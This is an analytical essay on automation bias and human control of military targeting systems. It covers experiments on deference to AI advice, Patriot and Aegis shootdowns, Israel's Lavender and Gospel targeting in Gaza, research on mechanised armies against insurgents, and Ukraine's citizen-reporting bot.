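In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot that had told them it could make mistakes gave its opinion, which was random. Participants, who had been reminded that a mistake could kill children, then answered again and decided whether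 to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgement 58.3% of the time in the first experiment (135 people, in a laboratory) and 67.3% in the second (423 people, online). These reversals lowered their accuracy from 72.1% before hearing the robot to 53.8% after it disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

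Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, worry that people will defer more to AI systems that seem human. Holbrook and colleagues found only a small effect. Participants reversed their decisions 67.9% of the time with a talkative humanoid robot and 65.1% with a plain machine that displayed text. But the study had no human adviser for comparison, and people unsure of what they saw for half a second might defer to anyone.

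In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant, then asked them to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in a hypothetical war. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the assistant then urged them to protect civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The groups are too small to rule out a modest difference, and no group answered twice without advice. Still, the results don't suggest that the cadets deferred to the robot because it was a machine.

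An experiment on approving strikes contrasts with Holbrook and colleagues' results. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found participants more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, especially if many civilians might die. They found no automation bias, and giving participants more detail removed the gap. One possible explanation is that people rely on a machine when they have lost their own evidence, as Holbrook's participants had, but grow wary when asked to take responsibility for deaths based on its information.

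*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education did on the aircraft test. The cadets, who took it in May 2025, were less than half as likely to follow mistaken advice from the machine and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI (Defense One, 2026). The result is encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited, who took a short survey for a small amount of course credit. West Point also selects its students, so their training may not explain the difference. The survey conditions also differed from those of a Patriot crew on duty at three in the morning.

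### Crews without automation also kill by mistake

Supporters of automation can cite the Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter pilot shot down in 1983. The ground controllers who ordered the attack had mistaken it for a spy plane, and no computer had classified the target for them.

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. *Machine Failing* lists the same shootdown among its accidents with roots in software and acquisition. Both accounts can be right, because Aegis recorded the airliner climbing but showed its altitude on a small separate screen. Crew members had to work out the trend themselves, and they reported that the plane was diving.

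Patriot's record in the 2003 war looks far worse per engagement than per coalition sortie. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one in 20,000. Neither figure measures how human crews would have performed with the same radar returns and no computer. Hawley thinks people could not cope with a large salvo of ballistic missiles unaided, and that distrusting the automation too much would also be dangerous.

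These examples are a good argument against removing the machine, but a much weaker one for removing the operator. A person and a computer that fail in different ways can catch each other's mistakes, but only if the operator can actually overrule the machine.

### When a veto works

An operator needs evidence that does not come from the machine. Petrov could ask whether five missiles made sense as a first strike, and the answer did not depend on whether the satellites were working. The crew that shot down the Tornado had one quick check, the electronic query, and its failure reinforced their mistake. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a worse situation, the "triage trap", in which software filters out competing explanations before a commander sees anything, so the commander can reject the single target on the screen but has nothing to compare it with.

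He also needs time, both during an emergency and before it. A general whose email prompted Hawley's study of the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks it unrealistic to expect anyone to stay vigilant through such a day. Fatigue adds to the problem. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 experiment on spotting undersea threats, found that tired participants became more confident in their false alarms and that automatic cues did not improve detection. Officers approving long lists of machine-made targets, as in Gaza, face a different kind of time pressure, with very little time for each name instead of a single minute of panic.

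Training matters because a veto is useless to someone who does not know when to suspect the machine. Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Before 2003, Patriot training relied on rote drills. Since then, instructors have taught crews to question the system's classifications, but the courses are not much longer and soldiers still move on before they become expert. Petrov was unusual in knowing his system's inner workings. Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer, writes for West Point's Modern War Institute that armies will rarely pair a machine with a person expert enough to audit it. Even experts need a clear display. Pilots are highly trained, but interfaces still contribute to their automation bias, according to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*.

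Making a system more accurate can worsen automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A crew that has seen Patriot classify many tracks correctly has little reason to doubt its next classification.

The last condition is a safe default, so that the system does the less harmful thing if nobody acts. Burak Oktenli, also writing for the Modern War Institute, proposes that a weapon should pause for a fixed period before any high-stakes action and abort the action unless a person authorises it. The control that enforces this should be outside the AI, so that an enemy cannot manipulate it by feeding the AI false inputs. This default would have saved the F/A-18, because nobody had meant to fire.

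A written rule restrains an operator less than a mechanical block does. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, covers the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down in January 2020, killing 176 people. Iran's investigators said that the operator had lost contact with his command and fired without the approval his instructions required. The launcher did not prevent him from firing without that approval.

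Holding fire can also be the more harmful choice. In February 1991, a software fault stopped a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia from engaging a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. After the F/A-18 was lost in 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the rule was never tested.

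## Approving machine-made targets in Gaza

The Israeli officers who approved targets in Gaza from October 2023 had weeks, whereas a Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to judge a single track. But software had given the officers tens of thousands of names, and some of them say they spent about 20 seconds on each. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) says that analysts must examine the evidence for every target themselves and that a commander decides on every strike.

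Most public knowledge of how these targets were approved comes from unnamed soldiers. For *'Lavender'*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. For *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley (2024) and his New York Times colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. People who talk to reporters may be more critical than those who stay silent, although some of these officers defended what they had done.

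### From phone records to an air strike

Put together, the soldiers' accounts describe roughly this sequence:

1. Israel controls Gaza's telephone networks. Unit 8200, its signals intelligence unit, collects intercepted calls and messages, and the army keeps its intelligence in a shared database called "the pool".
2. A program called Lavender compares nearly everyone in Gaza with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and scores them from 1 to 100. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant raises the score, as does changing phones or addresses often. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a possible target.
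3. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) combines the output of many algorithms and recommends places to strike, such as houses, tunnels and rocket launchers.
4. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", the army's store of approved targets.
5. Tracking programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, alert an officer when a wanted person comes home.
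6. Officers estimate how many civilians a strike would endanger and compare the number with the limit in force.
7. An officer with the necessary authority approves the strike, and the air force carries it out, sometimes hours later.

The IDF describes the software more modestly, with Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence about militants and the Gospel as a tool that suggests which objects an analyst should look into. It says the analyst must then examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. In its April 2024 reply to The Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one.

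That denial is hard to believe. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's AI centre gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said it had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. Abraham obtained footage of the lecture and the slides, and three people separately described Lavender's scores to The Washington Post. Even if Lavender is a database, that may not change much. GPS Daily's *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets* points out that Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas member, so a database of supposed members is in effect a list of potential targets.

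The two sides' claims about review are easier to reconcile. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who consider the tools a very preliminary part of targeting. That may well be true of the written procedure and of some units. At least eight officers told Kingsley that the amount of checking varied by unit. Some units confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said other units required only that Lavender had listed him. The army replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

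The Washington Post found a similar spread, with vetting that took from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the army cut the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence required to back up a Lavender prediction from two to one. According to one soldier, poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. The 20-second check was therefore probably limited to some units' handling of suspected junior militants early in the war.

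### The arithmetic of review

Lavender's list reached 37,000 names at its peak, according to Abraham's sources. The table shows how long it would take to review every name once, and how many reviewers working eight hours a day would be needed to finish in seven days.

| Time per name | Total hours | Reviewers needed to finish in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 4 |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 33 |
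| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 330 |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 3,300 |

According to The Washington Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre around the clock in the war's early days. If they had done nothing else, spending half an hour on each name would have taken them about eight days, and spending five hours on each would have taken eleven weeks.

The army could start bombing before it had reviewed all 37,000 people. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an earlier investigation of the Gospel, cites the army's statement that it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. That is about 430 a day, and many of them were not individual people. Spending half an hour on each would have taken 27 reviewers working eight-hour days, and spending five hours on each would have taken about 270. These estimates exclude the time spent on candidates who fail review and on checking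 again, shortly before a strike, who is in the house. Even so, a shortage of staff can't fully explain a 20-second check.

An officer whom Abraham calls B. said he checked dozens of names a day, spending 20 seconds on each. Ninety names would have taken him half an hour, though other duties may have filled the rest of his shift. Another officer said the checks were brief because a junior militant was not worth the manpower, and he accepted that the army would sometimes bomb the wrong person as a result.

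The same calculation is less informative for the 2026 war in Iran. The Center for Strategic and International Studies gives a figure of more than 1,000 American strikes in 24 hours with Maven's help, or about one every 86 seconds. But planners could have prepared many of those targets weeks earlier, so the pace of the strikes is a poor guide to how long anyone spent on each target.

### A 10% error rate

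About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand. They judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved the lists for general use. If the same rate held across all 37,000 names, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. With a sample of 300, the margin of error would put that number between roughly 2,400 and 5,000. An analysis from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, similarly infers that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians.

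The real number may have been higher. An error rate applies only to the score threshold at which it was measured, and B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. At times, he said, the system flagged police officers and civil defence workers. The manual check also tested for affiliation with Hamas, which was Gaza's government as well as an armed group, so some of the "correct" 90% may have been civilians. These figures can't be used to calculate a death toll, because there is no public figure for how many people on the list the air force bombed.

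The quick check would have caught few of these mistakes. It was meant to confirm that the target was a man, since Hamas's military wing has no women, and an officer could do it by listening to a voice on the phone. But most errors, according to B., arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, who would also have passed the check.

### What a reviewer could know

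Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, according to The Washington Post. Some units did not require them to do so. Senior commanders had the most authority to refuse a target, but they had the least reason to be suspicious because the reports they received did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person.

Unit 8200 had also lost some of the people best able to spot mistakes. In the years before the war, it cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders whom colleagues saw as resistant to AI. By October 2023, 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. An internal audit found that some of its language software misunderstood Arabic slang. For example, Hamas members often said "watermelon" to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish this from talk about the fruit.

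Estimates of civilian harm could also be wrong. Kingsley describes a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents had left each one. (It seems related to the evacuation-monitoring tool, one of four tools that Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed.) Officers usually assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. But power cuts took phones offline, and families who stayed often crowded together, so a house in a nearly deserted district could be full. The estimates also went out of date. Before one strike in November 2023, no one had checked on the target, a money changer, for seven hours. He had left, and the bomb killed two women.

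Reviewers rarely found out when they had been wrong, so an officer could approve targets for months without learning anything that would make him more careful. Petrov, by contrast, learned within minutes that the alarm was false, when the radars picked up nothing. Eleven officers told Kingsley that the military seldom tried to count the civilians a strike had killed, even when it reviewed the strike afterwards. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

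### Could they refuse?

Officially, an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander could each stop a strike, but Abraham's sources said superiors asked them to treat Lavender's choice of a person much like an order and shouted at them to produce more targets. Five officers told Kingsley that superiors encouraged many of their colleagues to propose a set number of targets each day. A soldier in the target centre told +972 Magazine that staff there felt judged by how many targets they produced.

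Automation bias probably played some part, but commanders had also told people to rely on the machine, and B. had a considered reason for trusting it. Everyone around him had lost someone on 7 October, and he thought a statistical method was safer than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. "The machine did it coldly," he said, adding that this made it easier. He may have been right about the grieving soldier, but that doesn't mean spending a few minutes reviewing the file would have made the decision worse.

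Officers did have some freedom to act without permission. The units that insisted on overhearing a confession were stricter than others, apparently by their own choice. Another of Abraham's sources added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

However, rejecting one target did little to slow the campaign. An officer called C. said that if something prevented an attack, his team moved on, because "you have another 36,000 waiting." A reviewer could save a household by rejecting a name, but the software had already supplied the next one, whereas the leadership in Beijing had needed a replacement for General Xu.

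Some intelligence staff have refused more openly. In 2014, well before Lavender, 43 reservists and veterans of Unit 8200 announced they would no longer take part in operations against Palestinians, and the army later dismissed them from the reserves. In April 2025, nearly a thousand current and former members of the air force called for the return of the hostages even if that meant ending the war, and around 250 people from Unit 8200 signed a letter in support. Neither letter announced a refusal to serve, but the army moved to dismiss active reservists who had signed the air force letter. That June, a few dozen intelligence reservists said they would take no further part in the Gaza campaign.

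There is no good public evidence that any of these letters changed how the army chose targets. The letters of 2025 dealt mainly with the hostages and the purpose of the war, and came long after the most intense bombing. The army had begun tightening some of its rules in November 2023, a change Kingsley links to a global outcry and a need to save ammunition. Inside the air force, analysts urged colleagues that November and December to use drones more often to look for civilians before a strike, but little or nothing changed for several weeks.

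The officers who talked to journalists may have had more effect than those who signed letters. Without them, the public would know little more than the army's own account, and later leaks led Microsoft to withdraw some services from an Israeli intelligence unit. The officers took a risk, since describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. But several had approved strikes before they spoke, including one who had approved strikes on hundreds of homes.

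### The software or the rules

The order of events suggests that the commanders' rules contributed more to the death toll than the rubber-stamp review that many critics blame. Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October, hours after the attack began, the high command authorised mid-ranking officers to strike even the lowest-ranking militants and to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars the limit had sometimes been five and had rarely reached ten. The general approval of Lavender's lists came about two weeks later.

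Israel targeted Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, under both sets of rules. In 2014 the air force telephoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof before it destroyed his home, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023 it bombed the house he was visiting without warning, killing him and 20 members of his family. Israel had known who he was for years, so a better check on his identity would not have saved any of them. Lavender also did not select the high-rises and public buildings that made up half of the targets in the first five days of the war. According to intelligence sources quoted by +972 Magazine, the army hit these largely to put pressure on Gaza's civilians.

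The software still mattered, because the army had to find junior militants before it could use its permission to bomb them. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day in 2021. In 2023 the air force used up much of its target bank within days. Without automation it would probably have had to slow down, or to bomb with even less idea of whom it was hitting. The army argues that its tools made strikes more accurate and reduced civilian harm. That could be true of any single strike even if total civilian harm rose, because there were so many more strikes.

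The effects of more targets and a higher civilian limit multiply. Suppose an army goes from bombing 10 houses a day, with a limit of 5 civilians each, to bombing 100 with a limit of 20. The number of civilians it allows itself to endanger rises from 50 a day to 2,000. The higher limit accounts for a fourfold increase and the extra targets for a tenfold one. Software can supply the extra targets only after commanders have decided to allow the bombing of junior militants at home with their families.

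Commanders could also have restrained the system without changing the software. On 8 October the high command set a daily cap of 500 on the number of civilians that all strikes together could endanger. Under that cap officers could have carried out at most 25 strikes a day endangering the full limit of 20 civilians each, however many names they had. The high command removed the cap two days later. B. remembered a similar restriction on individual strikes, although his figures differ somewhat from Kingsley's. He said that after the first week the limit for a junior militant fell from 15 civilians to five, which made attacks very difficult because officers could not bomb a house while the whole family was at home. Then commanders raised the limit again.

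## Guerrilla wars against mechanised armies

Lavender was a new attempt to solve the identification problem General Xu had raised in Beijing, that of telling opponents from the people around them. Before armies had software for this, they mostly depended on local people to tell them who the fighters were. Those people had some power over the army because they could keep quiet.

Mechanisation, the replacement of soldiers by vehicles and other machines, may have made armies worse at getting this help. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) argues that mechanisation is the main reason states that routinely beat guerrillas in the nineteenth century so often failed to in the twentieth.

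### Two centuries of insurgencies

Lyall and Wilson collected 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005. Each had at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side. The rebels had to fight as guerrillas, in small mobile groups that avoided open battle where possible and tried to win over part of the population. Lyall and Wilson excluded wars still going on at the start of 2006. Nearly half of the cases appear in none of the four standard datasets. The list probably misses some nineteenth-century rebels whom armies wiped out.

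They coded each war by its political result, not by who won the battles:

- In a win, the state destroyed the insurgent organisation or the war ended without political concessions. Britain won the second Boer War, and the Philippines crushed the Huk rebellion.
- In a draw, the state granted some of the rebels' demands. Colombia's M-19 disarmed in exchange for becoming a political party.
- In a loss, the state granted all or nearly all of them, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

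Great Powers won nearly 81% of their wars against insurgents before the First World War and 40% after it. The rate for other states fell by a similar amount, from 80% to 33%.

Lyall and Wilson measured mechanisation as the number of soldiers per vehicle in a state's forces the year before the war, counting tanks, armoured carriers and similar vehicles. They had this ratio for 167 wars after 1917 and sorted the wars into quarters. Forces in the least mechanised quarter had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, while those in the most mechanised had between 11 and 108.

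The expected probability that the state wins is 50% lower, in relative terms, for the most mechanised quarter of armies than for the least mechanised quarter, after allowing for terrain, outside support for the rebels and several other factors. The 95% interval for this reduction runs from 7% to 89%, so the effect could be slight or very large. The published coefficient implies that a state with a 40% chance of winning with the least mechanised type of army would have about a 21% chance with the most mechanised.

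The difference looks larger for helicopters. Since 1945, states have won 4 of the 32 wars in which they used more than 25 helicopters, compared with 41 of the other 103. But this is weaker evidence, because Lyall and Wilson counted tanks before each war and helicopters during it. A government that is losing has reason to send more helicopters, so in some wars the helicopters may have been a response to losing rather than a cause of it.

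### How vehicles might cost an army information

Until the First World War, armies got much of their food, water and fodder from local people by buying, requisitioning or looting it. Foraging could be brutal, but it forced soldiers to deal with these people constantly, and they learned who held power in a village, who hated whom and who might work for them. Even before 1917, armies supplied by rail did somewhat worse against insurgents, although the difference is on the edge of statistical significance.

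A mechanised army needs fuel and spare parts that no village can supply. Many of its soldiers drive, repair and guard vehicles, which leaves fewer to patrol on foot and talk to people. Its troops also tend to live on large, isolated bases. Villagers who might inform on the insurgents have to sleep in the village, and may not trust soldiers who drive back to a base at night. In Vietnam, officials usually judged the hamlets that marines protected on foot to be more politically reliable than similar hamlets under mechanised army units.

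Small differences in local knowledge matter because insurgents are usually a tiny share of the population. Suppose 500 of them live in a town of 100,000, and an army's method of spotting them catches 90% of the insurgents and wrongly picks out 1% of everyone else. The army will arrest 450 insurgents and 995 other people, so more than two-thirds of its prisoners will be innocent. For only a tenth of its prisoners to be innocent, it would have to wrongly pick out 0.05% of everyone else instead of 1%. Neighbours can help with this because they know things that a soldier passing in a tank can't, such as that a man out late every night is driving a taxi.

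The mistakes can also create new insurgents. If the army is as likely to punish the innocent as the guilty, civilians are no safer for staying out of the insurgency, and joining it may bring some protection.

### Two divisions in northern Iraq

National figures can't show whether information was the cause, so Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions that served in neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004.

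| | 101st Airborne | 4th Infantry |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Vehicles | 296 | 1,690 |
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| Helicopters | 161 | 96 |
| Patrols per day | 200–250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles |
| Arrests per day | 11 | 33 |
| Soldiers lost | 84 | 34 |

The 4th Division's patrol figure covers the whole 35,000-strong task force it belonged to, so the gap in patrols per soldier was even wider than it appears.

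The 101st Airborne Division handed out the number of an anonymous tip line on its patrols. Weekly tips from local people rose from none in May 2003 to about 150 by September and 370 by January 2004. The division's raids became more selective as the tips improved. The 4th Infantry Division arrested nearly 10,000 people, the most of any division in Iraq, and the Army's Inspector General concluded that it was "grabbing whole villages" because its soldiers could not work out who mattered. Some of its soldiers took relatives of suspected insurgents hostage.

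Insurgents and unknown attackers struck about five times a day in the 101st's area, compared with an average of about 25 for American Army divisions in Iraq. The 4th had the highest known rate. The small city of Sharqat lay on both sides of a river that separated the two divisions. Its mayor repeatedly asked for the 101st to take over the 4th's half, but the occupation authority refused because it did not want to set a precedent.

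Lyall and Wilson call this comparison suggestive, not definitive. Wilson had served in Iraq as a division's chief of plans, and many of the internal records come from the 101st. The 4th's area also included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace and the home of many of his generals, so one would expect more hostility there whichever division was in charge. Comparing a different pair of divisions might also have led to a different conclusion. The 1st Armored Division, a heavy unit, adopted methods much like those of the 101st, while the lightly equipped 82nd Airborne failed to adapt.

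The measure of mechanisation also suits the two divisions poorly. With 68 soldiers per vehicle, the 101st would rank in the most mechanised quarter of national armies, and it had more helicopters than the 4th. The comparison is therefore better evidence for patrolling on foot than for owning fewer machines.

It also shows that patrolling on foot is more dangerous for soldiers. The 101st lost about 0.4% of its soldiers and the 4th about 0.2%. A commander who wants to keep his soldiers alive has good reason to put them in armoured vehicles, even if this makes it harder to find the insurgents.

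### Is it the vehicles or how armies use them?

American soldiers also had habits that kept them away from Iraqis, and an army could change these habits without giving up its tanks. Sarah Sewall, quoted in Government Executive's *Costly Protection* (2007), traces the practice of keeping troops on large bases to the peacekeeping missions of the 1990s in the Balkans and Somalia, where commanders wanted to avoid tense encounters with civilians. The U.S. Marine Corps' official history *U.S. Marines In Iraq, 2004-2008* adds that the Army and the Marines had both spent the years since Vietnam preparing for conventional war, with little attention to gathering intelligence from the ground up.

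When a brigade of the 1st Armored Division arrived in Ramadi in 2006, insurgents held most of the city and carried out close to 100 attacks a day. According to Van Wie, a US Army infantry officer, the brigade first used its tanks to clear the insurgents out, then increased its foot patrols and set up 12 outposts around the city. Violence fell steadily over nine months, and local people helped the brigade find the remaining cells. Van Wie concludes that how an army uses its forces matters more than what they consist of. Some of the credit probably belongs to the Sunni tribes that turned against the insurgents in the same period, so the case is not a clean test of his claim. But it shows that heavy units can learn to get information.

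Armour may also protect civilians. Van Wie and Walden's *Excessive Force or Armored Restraint?* (2023) used data for each district and month in Iraq from 2004 to 2008, and found that mechanised units were associated with significantly fewer civilian casualties than units on foot. Van Wie says the difference probably spared hundreds of civilians. Soldiers under fire in the open tend to shoot back at once or call in artillery, while a crew behind armour has steadier guns, and its commander has time to check a target before anyone fires.

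This reasoning implies that operators far from the battlefield should be even more careful. But some of the officers who approved targets in Gaza spent 20 seconds on each name, although the people on their screens were not firing at them. Safety gives a soldier time to check, but he may not use that time unless his commanders want him to. Van Wie and Walden limit their theory to units that systematically respect the laws of war.

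*Rage and the Machines?* (Mehrl, 2023) examines conflicts around the world between 1989 and 2016. It compares each conflict with itself in different years, which removes fixed differences such as terrain. An increase from no armoured vehicles to nearly five per 100 soldiers is associated with government forces deliberately killing about 80 fewer civilians a year, but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The same increase is associated with rebels deliberately killing 190 more civilians a year, or 590 more with control variables included.

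Mehrl argues that armour makes a government's forces stronger but less well informed, and that these two effects push its killing of civilians in opposite directions and roughly cancel out. On this account, rebels turn to coercion because they are losing ground and civilian support. The finding on government killings would look the same if neither effect existed. Either way, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that mechanised armies generally kill more civilians because they can't tell them from rebels. Mehrl also found no effect on accidental deaths in combat.

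### Colonial wars, outside support and foreign occupation

The biggest change in Lyall and Wilson's data came around the First World War, when much else was changing as well as army vehicles. MacDonald (2013) argues in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* that nineteenth-century colonial powers won because of their political advantages. They had the will to keep fighting, other states left them alone, local collaborators were available, and they could choose which battles to fight. Their successors faced indifferent publics at home, hostile superpowers abroad and a shrinking supply of collaborators.

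If MacDonald is right, we can learn little about the effect of tanks by comparing Victorian armies with modern ones, because a local chief who no longer expects the empire to last has good reason to stop helping it, however its soldiers travel. MacDonald's argument also overlaps with the argument about information, since the collaborators often told an army whom to look for.

Lyall and Wilson have a partial answer. When they compared wars within the same decade, more mechanised armies still did worse. Their results also hold after they allow for differences between regions and for newly independent states. But political conditions also vary within a decade. In the 1950s, for example, France was fighting to keep Algeria, a territory across the sea, while the Philippine government was fighting rebels in its own country.

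They try to capture this difference by recording whether the state was an outside occupier. After 1917, occupation is associated with a 59% fall in the expected probability of victory (95% interval 27% to 86%). Before then, it made no significant difference. This fits MacDonald's account well, because it suggests that ruling foreigners by force became harder for political reasons.

Outside support for the rebels seems to matter even more. When insurgents had both foreign aid and a refuge in a neighbouring country, the state's expected probability of victory was 87% lower than when they had neither. The interval runs from 52% to 119%, and since no probability can fall by more than 100%, it is safer to conclude that the effect is large than to rely on the exact number. A large effect is plausible because an army can't easily arrest insurgents across a border, even if it knows who they all are,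 and foreign money makes rebels less dependent on local people.

The data also have a selection problem. Strong mechanised armies may scare off weak rebel groups, so only stronger groups fight them long enough to be counted. These armies would then lose more often even if their vehicles helped. The opposite bias is also possible, because states expecting trouble at home may buy more armoured vehicles. Mechanisation probably makes it somewhat harder to gather information, but the evidence that it caused states to lose most of these wars is much weaker than the evidence about outside support.

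### What insurgents won, and what it cost

When a state fails to win, the rebels don't necessarily take power. Djibouti's war against Afar rebels counts as a draw because the rebels laid down their arms and two of their leaders joined the cabinet. The data exclude insurgencies that had merely survived to 2006 without winning concessions. Even when the state loses completely, the outcomes differ. Britain left Aden, which became independent, while the Chinese Communists overthrew a government and ruled the country themselves.

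This helps explain an apparent conflict with *Does Warfare Matter?* (Balcells and Kalyvas, 2014), which found that governments tend to win irregular civil wars, in which weak rebels avoid open battle with a stronger army. Rebels do better in conventional wars, where both sides have something like an army. Lyall and Wilson include colonial wars and foreign occupations, from which the stronger side can withdraw, and they count every draw as a failure to win in their percentages. Guerrilla methods may be better at wearing down a foreign power or forcing a compromise than at capturing a capital.

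Irregular wars also last longer than other civil wars and bring more violence against civilians, according to Balcells and Kalyvas. Rebels do some of the killing, and Mehrl's results suggest that they kill more civilians when the army they face has more armour. Governments that can't find the insurgents sometimes kill or expel the population around them. Armed revolt is therefore a poor substitute for soldiers refusing to shoot. In Stephan and Chenoweth's data, violent campaigns reached their goals half as often as nonviolent ones.

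### Sensors instead of informants

Technology could now gather some of what soldiers in Iraq learned on patrol in 2003 and 2004, so Lyall and Wilson's claim that "no technological shortcuts" could replace that knowledge now looks too strong. One captain they interviewed listed what his soldiers knew about their sector, including sniper positions, abandoned buildings, manhole covers, shopkeepers, imams and the ethnic background of each neighbourhood. Drones could record most of the physical features on that list. Phone records could show who met whom, and police forces already use software to search for such patterns.

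In Gaza, the Israeli army had no soldiers living among the population before October 2023, yet it produced a list of up to 37,000 suspected militants, which no patrol could have done. The army judged 90% of Lavender's picks to be correct. In the town of 100,000, a method with that share of correct picks would make far fewer mistakes than the one in the example. But thousands of people may still have been on the Gaza list by mistake, and a neighbour might have caught errors such as a militant's phone that his brother now carried.

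Sensors such as cameras and phone intercepts could also let commanders learn about the population without putting soldiers at risk. The 101st gathered its tips by sending soldiers out on foot, where they were exposed to attack. If machines can supply enough of the same information, the risk to soldiers will do less to restrain governments fighting insurgents.

The residents of northern Iraq took part in the American system as informants. They knew far more than the soldiers did about who was planting bombs, and could withhold it without asking anyone. While the army depended on conversation, nobody else could easily replace them. Phone data changes this, because a resident who tells the army nothing still reveals where he goes and whom he calls. Insurgents can respond by leaving their phones at home and using messengers, although in Gaza changing phones often was enough to raise a person's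 score. (Phones can help insurgents organise as well, so an army that cuts the network to stop them also loses the data.)

It is less clear that sensors can replace the willing help an army needs after the fighting ends. The 101st's meetings with tribal leaders and its joint patrols with Iraqi forces depended on people choosing to work with it. Towards the end of its tour, Iraqis gave it less information because they did not yet trust the division that would replace it and were afraid of being exposed. A government may be able to do without such help if it only wants to find and kill members of an armed group, but to run a town afterwards it still needs people willing to serve in posts such as mayor.

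## Drone crews and citizen reporting in Ukraine

Ukrainians under Russian occupation can report a tank to their own army without meeting a soldier, while Iraqis who wanted to warn the 101st Airborne about a bomb had to trust the soldiers who had given them the phone number. Since the full-scale invasion of February 2022, the Ukrainian army has combined these reports with the work of small drone crews, volunteer workshops and thousands of microphones on poles. Most of these people want the system to work, so Ukraine is more useful for studying how dispersed operators work together than for learning when people refuse.

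### Reports from phones and microphones

Two weeks after the invasion, the government launched eVorog ("e-Enemy"), a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram. Users prove their identity through Diia, a government app, and then send photos, videos and locations of Russian forces. They have probably sent 674,000 reports. UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, gives that figure as the number of users, but it also counts 628,000 messages by September 2024, a figure that *eVorog bot has already been used by 628 thousand Ukrainians* gives as the number of users, one of whom had sent 347 reports. Use has fallen a lot since the first year. TVP World reported that by March 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, spoke of hundreds of reports a week.

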